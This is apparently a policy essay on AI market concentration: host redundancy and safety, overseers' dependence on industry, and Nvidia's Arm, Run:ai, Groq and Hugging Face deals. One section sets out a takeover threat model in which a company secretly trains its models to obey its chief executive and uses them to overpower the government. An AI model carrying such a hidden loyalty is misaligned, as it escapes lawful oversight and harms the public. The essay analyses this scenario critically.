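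The first formula applies to the release of a dangerous open-weight model. If the model helps people make a virus or break into computer networks, a criminal whom nine hubs turn away can download it from the tenth and share copies. The danger in this case comes from spreading power, which Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, claims a hub does. The formula also applies to theft, since every extra data centre that holds a secret model is another place to steal it from.

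Loss of service and wrongful exclusion both fit the second formula. A hospital that can run its diagnostic software on any of ten clouds loses the software only when all ten are down. Similarly, a researcher who wants to publish evidence that a popular model is unsafe can go to another host if one refuses, unless there is only one.

The damage from fraud and bad advice grows with the number of users. If each of the ten hosts serves a tenth of the public, the model reaches 20% of people on average, the same as with a single host. But a single host has a 20% chance of exposing everyone, while ten hosts have about a 3% chance of exposing at least half the public.

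In this example, having fewer hosts makes dangerous open-weight models safer, which is a difficulty for critics of consolidation. To do as well as the single host, each of the ten would have to cut its failure rate from 20% to about 2.2%. A large host may also be more careful than a small one. Heim and colleagues point out that AI companies sharing a cloud provider all benefit from its spending on security, though a successful attack on that provider could expose them all. But a host with no competitors has less reason to worry about a bad reputation. Nobody knows the real failure rates, so the example can't show how many hosts would be best.

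The assumption that hosts fail independently is also doubtful. Ten hosts might use the same scanning software or trust the same test results from the developer, and a model that got past one would then get past all. Suppose each host still fails 20% of the time, but the ten make a single shared decision half the time and decide independently the rest of the time.

| Harm occurs if | One host | Ten independent hosts | Ten hosts that share half their decisions |
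|---|---|---|---|
| any host fails | 20% | 89% | 55% |
| every host fails | 20% | about 1 in 10 million | 10% |

When one host's failure is enough to cause harm, shared decisions lower the risk because the hosts make fewer separate mistakes, but they greatly raise the risk that every host fails. If the ten hosts shared only 1% of their decisions, the risk of all ten failing would rise from one in ten million to one in 500. Marciniak notes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. Treating ten hosts as ten independent safeguards could therefore badly underestimate the risk that they all fail.

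The second formula also applies when different companies check the same model in turn. Suppose its developer, a hub and a cloud company each examine it before a customer can run it, and each misses the danger with probability 0.2. All three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one company owns all three and simply accepts the developer's verdict, the probability goes back up to 20%. (A customer who runs the downloaded model on its own computers skips the cloud company's check anyway.)

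Horizontal and vertical mergers can affect safety in opposite ways. A merger between two hubs raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it leaves one fewer place where a dangerous model could get through undetected. If a hub instead merges with a developer, the public may lose an independent assessment of that developer's models, even though the merger does not raise the index.

### Overseers that depend on the companies they oversee

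Anyone who wants to check a frontier developer's claims needs information and computing power, and often has to get both from the industry. Marciniak warns that researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about their models. Cloud companies give some universities free credits, which help but may also steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform.

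If officials get detailed information, they have to protect it. Sastry and colleagues expect that a regulator with reports from every frontier developer would be an unusually attractive target for spies. An employee who left the regulator for one of those developers could also bring rivals' secrets. With only a few developers, each set of secrets would be worth more to the others, and officials looking for a job in the field would have fewer potential employers.

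A company can also control how others study its products. Marciniak observes that terms of service can define what research is allowed and when the company may suspend an account. For example, if a laboratory used Google Cloud to test whether Gemini will help write malicious software, Google could stop the work by withdrawing access to either the model or the computers. If the laboratory used another company's cloud, it might lose access to Gemini but would keep its computers and results.

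Large companies can also try to shape the rules. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says capture and centralised control of AI are the biggest danger because AI will mediate "all of our information diet". TVW also reports a worry among sceptics that talk of AI catastrophe could lead to regulations that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors. That is plausible for rules with high fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more.

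Companies can also defy a government or threaten to leave. Khomyanin and Prufer (2025) describe how the social network X ignored deadlines from Brazil's Supreme Court and dismissed its local staff to avoid accountability. The court banned X in Brazil until it complied, and froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. Musk's range of businesses gave the court more assets to freeze, so size does not always favour the company. But Brazilians could do without X for a while. A country whose banks, hospitals and ministries all ran on one company's cloud would suffer much more from a ban, and the company would know this when deciding whether to comply.

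### Whether a company could outgrow its government

Cotra worries that a company could become too powerful for any court to restrain. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. She expects that auditors, police and armies will come to depend on AI for protection in the same way. As long as several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's AI to defend itself against another's.

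That balance could fail if AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, because a small lead in time could then become a very large lead in ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If the ability of AI systems, on some scale, doubles every six months, the leader's models are about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If ability doubles every half-month, three months contain six doublings, and the leader's models are 64 times as capable. The government might then have to rely on the leader's own AI to defend itself against the leader.

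In Cotra's account, the company could exploit this in two ways. It could secretly train its models to obey its chief executive and then sell them to the army and police. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra doubts that keeping several companies at the same level would work as a precaution, because nobody can engineer such a balance precisely and a closer race would leave less time to make the models safe. She is more interested in requiring AI companies to sell any model that they use internally. She would also have them train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop anyone from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both rules. If the first rule made a company sell its most dangerous model, one bad customer might be enough to cause harm,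 a risk that Cotra doesn't discuss.

Separate ownership of the chips provides another check on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a cloud company could cut them off, or a government could order it to. Google owns its chips, so no cloud company could cut it off. The check would have to be used before a developer could buy its own data centres or become too important to cut off.

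No company is close to having this kind of power on economic measures. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, none earns even 1% of the world's GDP. Governments may also take control before one gets close. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on violence by taking control of each powerful new technology, from tanks to supercomputers, and that they will do the same with frontier AI. He points out that US officials are already considering restrictions on open-source models and moving control of AI policy towards the intelligence agencies. He fears that state control could itself concentrate power dangerously.

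Nobody can put a reliable probability on a company outgrowing its government. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method, so they are largely judgement. Forecasts of a corporate takeover have the same problem, because forecasters have no comparable cases to test their methods on. The strongest part of Cotra's argument is the mechanism, which depends on how suddenly AI speeds up its own development.

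If the danger is real, it isn't obvious that the state should take over. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively prefers a government to lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence, because company boards were neither designed nor tested for governing political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. But Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* gives a reason to worry about governments too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and automation could make all of them less necessary. Ball works for OpenAI, which would lose from nationalisation, though he writes that the views are his own.

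Garrido-Merchán looks for an alternative in the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities with several overlapping authorities can manage shared resources well. Her evidence came from irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. No member of those communities could grow strong enough in a few months to overpower all the others, so her cases are a poor guide to what would happen if an AI company could do so.

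## Nvidia's earlier deals and the limits of merger review

Most oversight of powerful companies starts after they have become powerful, but merger review lets officials stop two companies from combining. Three Nvidia deals received very different amounts of review. Nvidia agreed to buy the chip designer Arm in 2020 and the software start-up Run:ai in 2024. In 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, a rival chip company, and hired Groq's leading engineers. Authorities had more than a year to examine the Arm deal and a few months to examine the Run:ai deal, but the Groq deal took effect without any review.

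### Arm, a supplier to Nvidia's rivals

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company, from the Japanese investment group SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm licenses its processor designs to hundreds of chip companies, including Nvidia. AnandTech's *United States FTC Files Lawsuit to Block NVIDIA-Arm Acquisition* describes broad discomfort among regulators and in the industry that one chipmaker would own a supplier so many others used.

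On 2 December 2021, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's acquisition of Arm. Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) points out that the two companies did not compete with each other, so the FTC challenged the deal as a vertical merger. The FTC (2021) alleged that the combined company would have the means and incentive to stifle competing next-generation technologies, including some used in data centres.

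Owning Arm would have given Nvidia the means to hurt its competitors. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Sues NVIDIA to Block ARM Acquisition* calls Arm a critical supplier to most of them. Arm also puts a lot of work into helping licensees use its designs. Nvidia could therefore have hurt a rival without refusing it a licence, for example by answering its engineers' questions slowly or sending it the newest design a few months late. Outsiders would have struggled to prove that this was deliberate.

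The incentive depends on how much more Nvidia earns from a sale than Arm does. Suppose Arm collects $5 for each processor that a rival sells, and Nvidia makes a profit of $1,000 whenever a customer buys its product instead. If an independent Arm withholds a design, it loses $5 per processor and gains nothing. If Nvidia owns Arm, it also loses the $5, but it gains $1,000 each time one of the rival's customers switches to Nvidia. More generally, withholding the design pays if

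D × m > r

where D is the fraction of the rival's lost sales that go to Nvidia, m is Nvidia's profit on a sale and r is the lost royalty. With these invented numbers, Nvidia gains if more than one lost sale in 200 comes its way.

Other licensees might have noticed and moved to a different design, and Nvidia would have lost their royalties too. No court decided how strong the incentive was, because Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022.

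The FTC sued nearly 15 months after the deal was announced, and the European Union opened an investigation only in autumn 2021. Authorities in the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea were also still examining the deal. The delay hurt Nvidia and SoftBank most. It did little harm to Arm's licensees, since Arm stayed independent in the meantime.

### Run:ai, a company with almost no revenue

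If ten research teams have 100 GPUs each, some teams' GPUs will sit idle while other teams wait for one. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, sells software that pools the chips and assigns them to jobs as needed. Nvidia announced in April 2024 that it would buy the company, for $700 million according to CRN's *Nvidia’s Run:ai Acquisition Gets Approved By EU Regulator*.

Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger if their revenue exceeds thresholds in the EU Merger Regulation. Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai fell below those thresholds because Run:ai had negligible revenue. The deal reached the Commission by a longer route, described in the Commission's announcement, which EU Reporter reproduced as *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

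Under its call-in power, Italy's competition authority can require companies to notify a merger below the national thresholds if it sees a concrete risk to competition. It used this power on Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. On 30 September 2024 it asked the Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, which lets member states refer mergers that affect trade within the EU and threaten competition at home. The Commission accepted on 31 October, and Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November. The Commission then had 25 working days to approve the purchase or open an in-depth investigation. It approved the purchase without conditions on the last of those days, 20 December.

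The Commission found that Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data-centre GPUs. But it concluded that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with other companies' scheduling software, because widely used tools keep the two compatible. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. The Commission also considered whether Nvidia might make Run:ai's software work badly with other companies' GPUs. That seemed unlikely to matter much, because Run:ai had no significant position in its market and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own.

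ARTICLE 19's *European Commission* criticises the approval. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, had joined other organisations on 10 December in asking for an in-depth investigation. It feared that Nvidia would use Run:ai's software to reinforce its dominance in GPUs. Run:ai's competitors had the most to lose, so their evidence is a good reason to side with the Commission on compatibility. The finding about Run:ai's market position is less reassuring, because a start-up with hardly any revenue will nearly always look unimportant, even if it would have become a serious competitor had nobody bought it.

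### The dispute over small mergers

Italy made its request less than four weeks after the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the use of Article 22. On 3 September 2024 the court held that member states could not refer a merger they had no jurisdiction to review, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia Run:AI referral* explains. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. The Commission had reviewed that deal after referrals from countries whose own merger laws did not cover it. Run:ai was the first Article 22 referral that the Commission accepted after the judgment, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. Italy had jurisdiction over Run:ai only because its authority had chosen to use a discretionary power.

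Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025, even though the Commission had approved the deal. Nvidia argues that call-in powers are loosely defined and that officials use them after the fact, so referrals based on them violate legal certainty and equal treatment (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). It also argues that Italy's request came too late. At a hearing in March 2026, Nvidia told the judges that the referral affected all its present and future deals (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026). The General Court had not ruled by mid-June.

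Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority says in Boyce's *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (2026) that a victory for Nvidia would leave national authorities to review the same deal separately and at different times. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them. Gray thinks the powers are good for business because countries have raised their normal review thresholds while introducing them. Ireland expected its new thresholds to free about half of its roughly 100 mergers a year from review. Gray adds that, apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine countries have called in only one merger each.

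Nvidia's complaint is fair because a company can't know in advance whether an official will call in its deal. But a fixed revenue threshold would have missed the Run:ai deal. A threshold based on purchase price might catch similar deals without leaving the choice to officials.

The General Court has already rejected a challenge to another Article 22 referral, which concerned the drinks company Brasserie Nationale, according to the European Commission. That ruling does not settle Nvidia's case, because the referral came from Luxembourg, which had no merger law at the time. The EU originally wrote Article 22 for countries in that position. Italy has a merger law, and it referred a Nvidia deal that fell below that law's thresholds.

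A judgment of 9 September 2026 may matter more for how the Commission assesses such deals once it can review them. The General Court upheld the Commission's decision to stop Booking, the dominant hotel-booking site in Europe, from buying the flight-booking company Etraveli. The deal might have raised Booking's share of the hotel market by only a few tenths of a percentage point, according to Mondaq's *A Few Tenths Of A Per Cent Was Enough*. But the court accepted that a merger can be unlawful if it makes an existing dominant position harder to escape.

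The Commission's published reasons for approving Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai mostly concern compatibility. Under the argument that succeeded against Booking, officials could also have asked whether customers who relied on Run:ai would become less likely to leave Nvidia, even if everything stayed compatible. They might still have approved the purchase because Run:ai was small. Booking can still appeal on points of law.

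### Groq and the licence-and-hire deal

Groq designs chips for inference, the running of finished models, where Nvidia faces more competition than in training. On 24 December 2025 the two companies announced that Nvidia would license Groq's technology and hire many of its key employees, including its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can still license the same technology to others. Groq remained in business under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service running, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Fuels Fears of AI Chip Monopoly*.

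Most reports put the price of Nvidia's Groq deal at $20 billion. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* notes that Reuters reported $17 billion, and that nobody has established whether the two figures cover the same things.

Companies that make large acquisitions in the United States must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and wait, usually 30 days, before closing the deal. Officials can use that time to ask for documents or prepare a lawsuit. A deal to license a company's technology and hire its employees can avoid the wait because neither part looks like an acquisition. A company that grants a non-exclusive licence keeps its technology, and employees are free to change jobs. Nvidia and Groq did not file their deal for review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*.

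Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal think Nvidia effectively bought Groq. In a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argue that the licence is worth much less to other companies now that the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. The price supports their view, since even $17 billion was about two and a half times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq in September 2025. (The Next Web gives a lower valuation of $3.5 billion.) Nvidia probably would not have paid that much for designs its competitors could also license unless it put a very high value on the engineers or on keeping them from a competitor.

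Nvidia replies that it did not acquire Groq and that Groq remains an independent business, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia Groq Deal*. The deal may also have benefits, since Nvidia can probably bring Groq's technology to far more customers than Groq could. A rule that stopped engineers from joining a large company would also harm the engineers.

A US federal regulation requires officials to disregard any device companies use to avoid merger review and to judge the transaction by its substance. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to The Next Web's summary of a New York Times report. Investigators want to know whether Nvidia chose the deal's structure to avoid review. They could seek fines but are unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. They would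 have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger, although control of Groq never changed hands.

The senators put similar questions to Nvidia, asking why it had not bought Groq and what share of Groq's workforce it was hiring. They wanted answers by 3 April 2026. In a separate letter about such deals across the industry, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both antitrust agencies to block or reverse any that broke the law. They cited a report that the FTC's chairman had said his agency would review such deals.

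An ordinary review might not have stopped Nvidia's deal with Groq. If Nvidia held between 60% and 86% of the market, Groq would have needed a share of roughly 0.6% to 0.8% for the deal to raise the concentration index by 100 points, the threshold in the US guidelines. Groq's share may have been smaller. If so, officials would have had to argue that Groq was about to become a serious competitor. They could have supported that argument with the companies' internal documents, much as the FTC did with the heart-valve makers.

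Nvidia had already announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology by the time the senators wrote their letter on 19 March 2026. The senators also reported that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its work, but that the talks ended after the licensing deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. This is what one would expect if a competitor had disappeared, although OpenAI might have chosen Nvidia anyway. Groq has since been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild.

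Nvidia has made similar deals with other companies. In September 2025 it licensed technology from Enfabrica, which makes systems for connecting large numbers of AI chips, and reportedly spent more than $900 million. It also paid the AI developer Poolside $6 billion for a licence and hired 109 of its staff. The Next Web argues that repetition makes it harder to treat each deal as an isolated commercial decision. It also suggests that EU law may have the same gap, because neither licensing nor hiring obviously counts as a merger, and a call-in power is of little use without one.

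US antitrust agencies are reconsidering their merger filing rules. A district court struck down the form the FTC introduced in 2025, and the agencies asked for comments in March 2026 on what should replace it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026). They also asked whether to change the reporting thresholds and the exemptions for minority stakes and passive investments. None of the examples Greenberg Traurig lists concerns deals that combine licences with hiring. The agencies expected to decide their next steps by the end of 2026.

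### The inquiry into Nvidia's conduct

Competition authorities can also investigate a company's conduct even when it isn't buying another company. The Justice Department began examining Nvidia's conduct under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. According to Kirkwood, officials asked whether Nvidia gave better prices and supply to customers who bought its complete systems, in addition to the concerns about exclusivity behind the 2024 subpoena. Nvidia acknowledged that it gave chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. That could be a sensible way to ration scarce chips or a way to reward loyal customers, and investigators would need Nvidia's internal records to tell which.

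A later Reuters report, carried by NDTV, cites two unnamed people who say officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered customers larger allocations of AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. For example, if a cloud company needed 10,000 GPUs but could get only 6,000 without also buying Nvidia's network switches, it might turn down a better switch from another company to get the rest. If Nvidia did this, the Groq deal gave it another product to sell in the same way.

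One of the two people also said that the department had examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which develops open-source software that helps run supercomputers, including some that matter for national security. AI specialists worried about losing access to the software, and Nvidia has promised to keep it open and supported. The purchase is relevant to the Run:ai decision because both companies' software schedules jobs on large clusters. In December 2024 the Commission was reassured by the number of alternatives to Run:ai, and it could not have known that Nvidia would buy another scheduling company a year later.

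Officials have also looked at Run:ai and are asking about Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, according to reports. The Justice Department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law or brought a case. Both the department and Nvidia declined to comment on the inquiry.

Nvidia's closeness to the government makes the inquiry harder to judge from outside. In November 2026 Trump and other senior officials pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month. Attorney General Todd Blanche helped Huang get his job back by vouching for him, partly because Nvidia had cooperated with investigations into suspected chip smuggling by two of its customers, according to Hindustan Times' *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*. Blanche's department is also conducting the antitrust inquiry, which is separate from the smuggling investigations,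 but Reuters found no indication that Trump was involved in it.

Conduct investigations elsewhere have also been slow or exposed to politics. French officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. Almost three years later, France's competition authority said its investigation was nearly complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Kirkwood recounts that China investigated whether Nvidia had kept the promises it made when it bought the networking company Mellanox, then dropped the case after trade agreements with the United States. From the start, some observers had seen that case as retaliation for US export controls.

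### What officials knew and what they could do

| | Arm | Run:ai | Groq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | September 2020 | April 2024 | 24 December 2025 |
| Power to act in advance | Several authorities could try to block the deal | The Commission could block it, once Italy had referred it | No filing, so no waiting period |
| Time taken | Nearly 15 months to the FTC's lawsuit | About five months to Italy's request and eight to approval | Inquiry opened soon after the announcement, with no case brought |
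| Result | Abandoned in February 2022 | Approved without conditions | In effect, with a product announced by March 2026 |

All three deals were public, and the Justice Department took an interest in Groq almost at once, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. The deals differed in whether Nvidia had to wait for regulators to decide before going ahead. Arm stayed independent throughout its slow review, but the inquiry into Groq has moved slowly enough that Nvidia has had time to absorb the engineers and design products around their work.

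The Commission could have blocked Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, but only because Italy had a call-in power and chose to use it. The General Court may still rule that this was not enough to give the Commission jurisdiction. If it does, Nvidia's next purchase of a small company could be as hard to review in advance as the Groq deal was.

A safety institution that wanted a say in who owns AI infrastructure would face the same difficulty. It would need a rule that made companies wait before completing a deal, and that covered transfers of staff and technology as well as shares. Acting after the deal is a poor substitute in a business that depends so heavily on a few engineers, because a court can't order Groq's former engineers to return to Groq the way it can order a company to sell a subsidiary.

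## Nvidia's agreed purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is an ordinary acquisition, so officials can examine it before it takes effect, which they could not do with Groq. Nvidia signed the agreement on 2 September 2026 and announced it the next day.

Hugging Face stores files for developers and writes much of the software they use to open them. A downloaded model is mostly a list of numbers, so a developer needs a program to perform the right calculations with them. Hugging Face's Transformers library lets developers do this for hundreds of model designs, usually with a few lines of code. The company also employs developers of llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary laptops, and publishes tools for scoring models on standard tests.

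All of this software is free, and Hugging Face earns money from paid accounts and hosting. A hosting customer picks a model and a type of processor, then pays for the time the model runs on servers that Hugging Face arranges. The bank that wanted Nvidia's Nemotron model could use Hugging Face to find it, test it, adapt it and rent the chips to run it on. The platform's owner can therefore influence which model a customer tries, how fast it runs and which company supplies the chips.

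### The price and the earlier refusal

Nvidia will pay Hugging Face's shareholders about $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1.0 billion in shares to keep its employees, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. This is Nvidia's largest acquisition, although it reportedly paid more for Groq's licence and staff.

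Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Bets $12.9B On Hugging Face*, citing The Information, reports that Hugging Face's revenue was running at about $150 million a year, up from roughly $100 million a few months earlier. The full price is about 86 times that revenue. Nvidia can afford it. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia bags Hugging Face, AI models play leapfrog* (2026) puts its cash flow in the previous quarter alone at $24 billion. Even if Nvidia earned nothing from the hub, roughly $17 billion of additional chip sales, at a gross margin of about 75%, would cover the price.

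Nvidia already owned a small part of Hugging Face, having joined a $235 million funding round in 2023 that valued the company at $4.5 billion. In 2025, a year before Hugging Face agreed to a full takeover, Nvidia offered to invest another $500 million at a valuation of $7 billion, which would have bought about 7% of the shares. (International Business Times Australia calls this an offer to buy the whole company, which doesn't fit the $7 billion valuation.) Hugging Face refused because it did not want one dominant investor to sway its decisions, according to Business Standard's *The $13 billion Hugging Face deal would crown Nvidia king of AI*, a column from Bloomberg.

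Some of Nvidia's competitors will profit from the sale. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). A shareholder with 1% of the company would receive about $119 million. These chip companies are the most likely to complain to regulators about the deal, but they would lose their payout if regulators blocked it.

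### Why the concentration index barely moves

Hugging Face sells no chips, so the purchase adds nothing to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for accelerators. Its revenue is less than 0.1% of worldwide spending on cloud services. If Nvidia had 1% of the cloud market, the deal would add less than 0.2 points to the index for that market.

The result for model hubs depends on how officials define the market. Nvidia runs its own online catalogue, NGC, where developers can download models and software for its chips. If Hugging Face had 80% of a market that included such catalogues, the index would start above 6,400, and US officials would presume the merger illegal if it added more than 100 points. It would do so if Nvidia's catalogue had more than 0.625% of the market (100/(2 × 80)). Nobody has good enough figures to say whether it does, and the loss of such a small competitor would probably not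 be the main objection to the deal.

The US merger guidelines have other tests for vertical deals. Officials can ask whether the merged company could limit access to something its rivals need, or use a dominant position in one market to gain one in another. For either test, they have to work out what Nvidia could do with Hugging Face's model hub.

### How a chip seller could favour itself

When a developer releases a new kind of model, engineers have to write code that runs it efficiently on each type of chip. Much of this work happens on or around Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) describes the hub as an important place for hardware designers to test and optimise their products.

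Suppose an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip could run a new model equally fast, and each rents for $2 an hour. On release day, Hugging Face's library contains well-tuned code only for the Nvidia chip, so the AMD chip runs at 60% of its possible speed. The AMD chip's owner would have to cut the price to $1.20 an hour to match Nvidia's cost per word. If AMD's code arrived a month later, many customers would already have built their systems around Nvidia.

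Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting many kinds of accelerator. The AMD chip in this example is supported, because the model runs on it from the first day. Nvidia has not promised that rivals' code will be ready at the same time or run equally well. Delays would also be hard to interpret, since engineers have an innocent reason to start with the most common chip. Kirkwood recounts that France's competition authority was already concerned in 2024 about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software.

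Nvidia could also steer customers less visibly, through the order of search results. The hub hosts 3 million models, so people mostly try those on the first page. Nvidia has published more than 500 of them, about one in every 6,000. It could move its models up by ranking results partly on how fast a model runs on Nvidia's chips, which would also help customers who own those chips. Higher positions would bring more downloads, which would then seem to justify the ranking. Even if outsiders repeated the same searches every week, they would struggle to tell favouritism from popularity. Nvidia has said that developers "will choose the models they want", but it has made no commitment about how search results will be ordered.

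Customers who want Hugging Face to host a model have to choose where it will run, and many people accept the default. Nvidia could make its own computing capacity the default. It previously sold computing time through a service called DGX Cloud, and committed billions of dollars to cloud capacity. The Information reported that Hugging Face could help Nvidia use this capacity, according to Asianet Newsable. Huang promised that developers would choose their own clouds and hosting providers. A default they could change would preserve that choice and still send Nvidia a lot of business.

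Nvidia could also learn about its rivals' plans. Axios notes that the purchase would let it see which models are becoming popular, which datasets customers download and which model designs they use. Hugging Face also has more sensitive information, because companies store unreleased models privately on the hub and developers often show it new designs before launch so that the library can support them on the first day. Nvidia could use this knowledge to plan its next chip or prepare a competing Nemotron model.

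Nvidia's announcement includes no promise about this information. The usual remedy is a firewall that keeps one part of a company from seeing another part's data. When Broadcom bought the networking company Brocade in 2017, the FTC required Broadcom to wall off the confidential information it held as a supplier to Brocade's rival Cisco.

Whether Nvidia would want to steer customers depends on what it might lose. If M is total spending on chips for open models and s is Nvidia's share of it, then steering pays when

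s′ × M′ > s × M

where s′ and M′ are the share and the spending afterwards. If Nvidia's share is 86%, steering can raise it to 100% at most, so Nvidia would lose money if open-model spending fell by more than 14%. With a share of 60%, it could gain even if spending fell by almost 40%. A company that already sells most of the chips has less to gain from tilting the market than from helping it grow, which supports Nvidia's claim that it wants an open hub.

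This restraint is weaker than it looks. Developers who left Hugging Face in protest might keep buying Nvidia's chips, so their leaving need not reduce Nvidia's sales much. Nvidia might also steer customers if it risked losing market share, for example because Google was selling many more of its TPUs to outside buyers.

### Who could hold Nvidia to its promises

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a commentator's tracker of corporate promises, lists four promises: Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI industry, anyone can keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, other companies' chips will still be supported, and developers will not need Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia put the first three in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the only source for the fourth is a statement by Huang.

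The filing gives developers limited protection. Investors can sue a company that knowingly misleads them, but most developers are not investors in Nvidia, and a company that later changes its plans has not necessarily lied. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, but does not have to. In its announcement, Nvidia did not say how long its promises would last or name anyone outside the company to check them.

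When Huang resigned in November 2026, Nvidia did not say whether his departure changed its plans for the hub, according to Infobae's *La salida de Jensen Huang de Nvidia pone en duda el apoyo* (2026). The researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that Huang's departure would be very bad for open models in the United States. Huang has since returned, but a promise about a platform that so many companies use should not depend on who runs Nvidia.

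A competition authority could make the promises binding by attaching them to its approval. China imposed seven conditions when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, and kept two of them secret. In September 2025 Chinese officials made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Nvidia said the finding concerned its compliance with US export controls. Conditions can therefore still bind a company years after a deal closes, but a government may enforce them for its own reasons, and outsiders can't check whether a company is complying with secret ones.

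Delangue also argues in Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal* that there is structural protection because much of Hugging Face's technology is open source. If Nvidia made the Transformers library slower on AMD's chips, anyone could copy the code, fix it and publish a competing version. This protects the libraries fairly well but does little for search ranking or hosting, because a copy of the code doesn't include Hugging Face's 18 million users or the files they have uploaded. Developers can put their models on other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, but each developer has a reason to stay where most of the users are.

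The most useful promise would be one that outsiders could measure. For instance, Nvidia could publish how long each chipmaker waits for Hugging Face's engineers to accept its code, and let an auditor inspect the ranking formula. Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the deal closes, whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. That would be a stricter standard than Nvidia has accepted.

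### Whether the sale spreads power

Delangue wrote in 2024, "Concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI!" He sees Hugging Face as a remedy because it gives people models they can run and change without a large AI company's permission. He now argues that the platform needs more computing power and support than it can provide alone, according to The Next Web (2026). He wants it to grow from 18 million users to 100 million. He and his two co-founders will join Nvidia with the rest of the staff, and he told reporters they would keep running the platform independently, DW reports.

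Free distribution is expensive. If 100,000 people downloaded the 240-gigabyte Nemotron model, Hugging Face would have to send 24 million gigabytes, which would cost $240,000 at an illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte. A larger company could pay such bills more easily, and Nvidia has a better reason to pay them than most buyers would because it can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. Salesforce, which reportedly also wanted to buy Hugging Face, sells business software and would have gained less from free downloads.

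But Hugging Face didn't necessarily need a single owner to get money. In 2023 it raised money from several competing chip companies at once. Business Standard suggests the higher price and interest from other buyers may explain why Hugging Face changed its mind. Delangue could sincerely believe that the sale will help open AI, but he also has a large financial interest in the sale.

Critics think a platform stops being neutral when one of the competitors buys it, even if the new owner behaves well. The Indian Express expects chipmakers to rely less on Hugging Face once Nvidia owns it. It compares the deal with SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, an AI coding tool. OpenAI then announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it could not be sure SpaceX would honour its contract.

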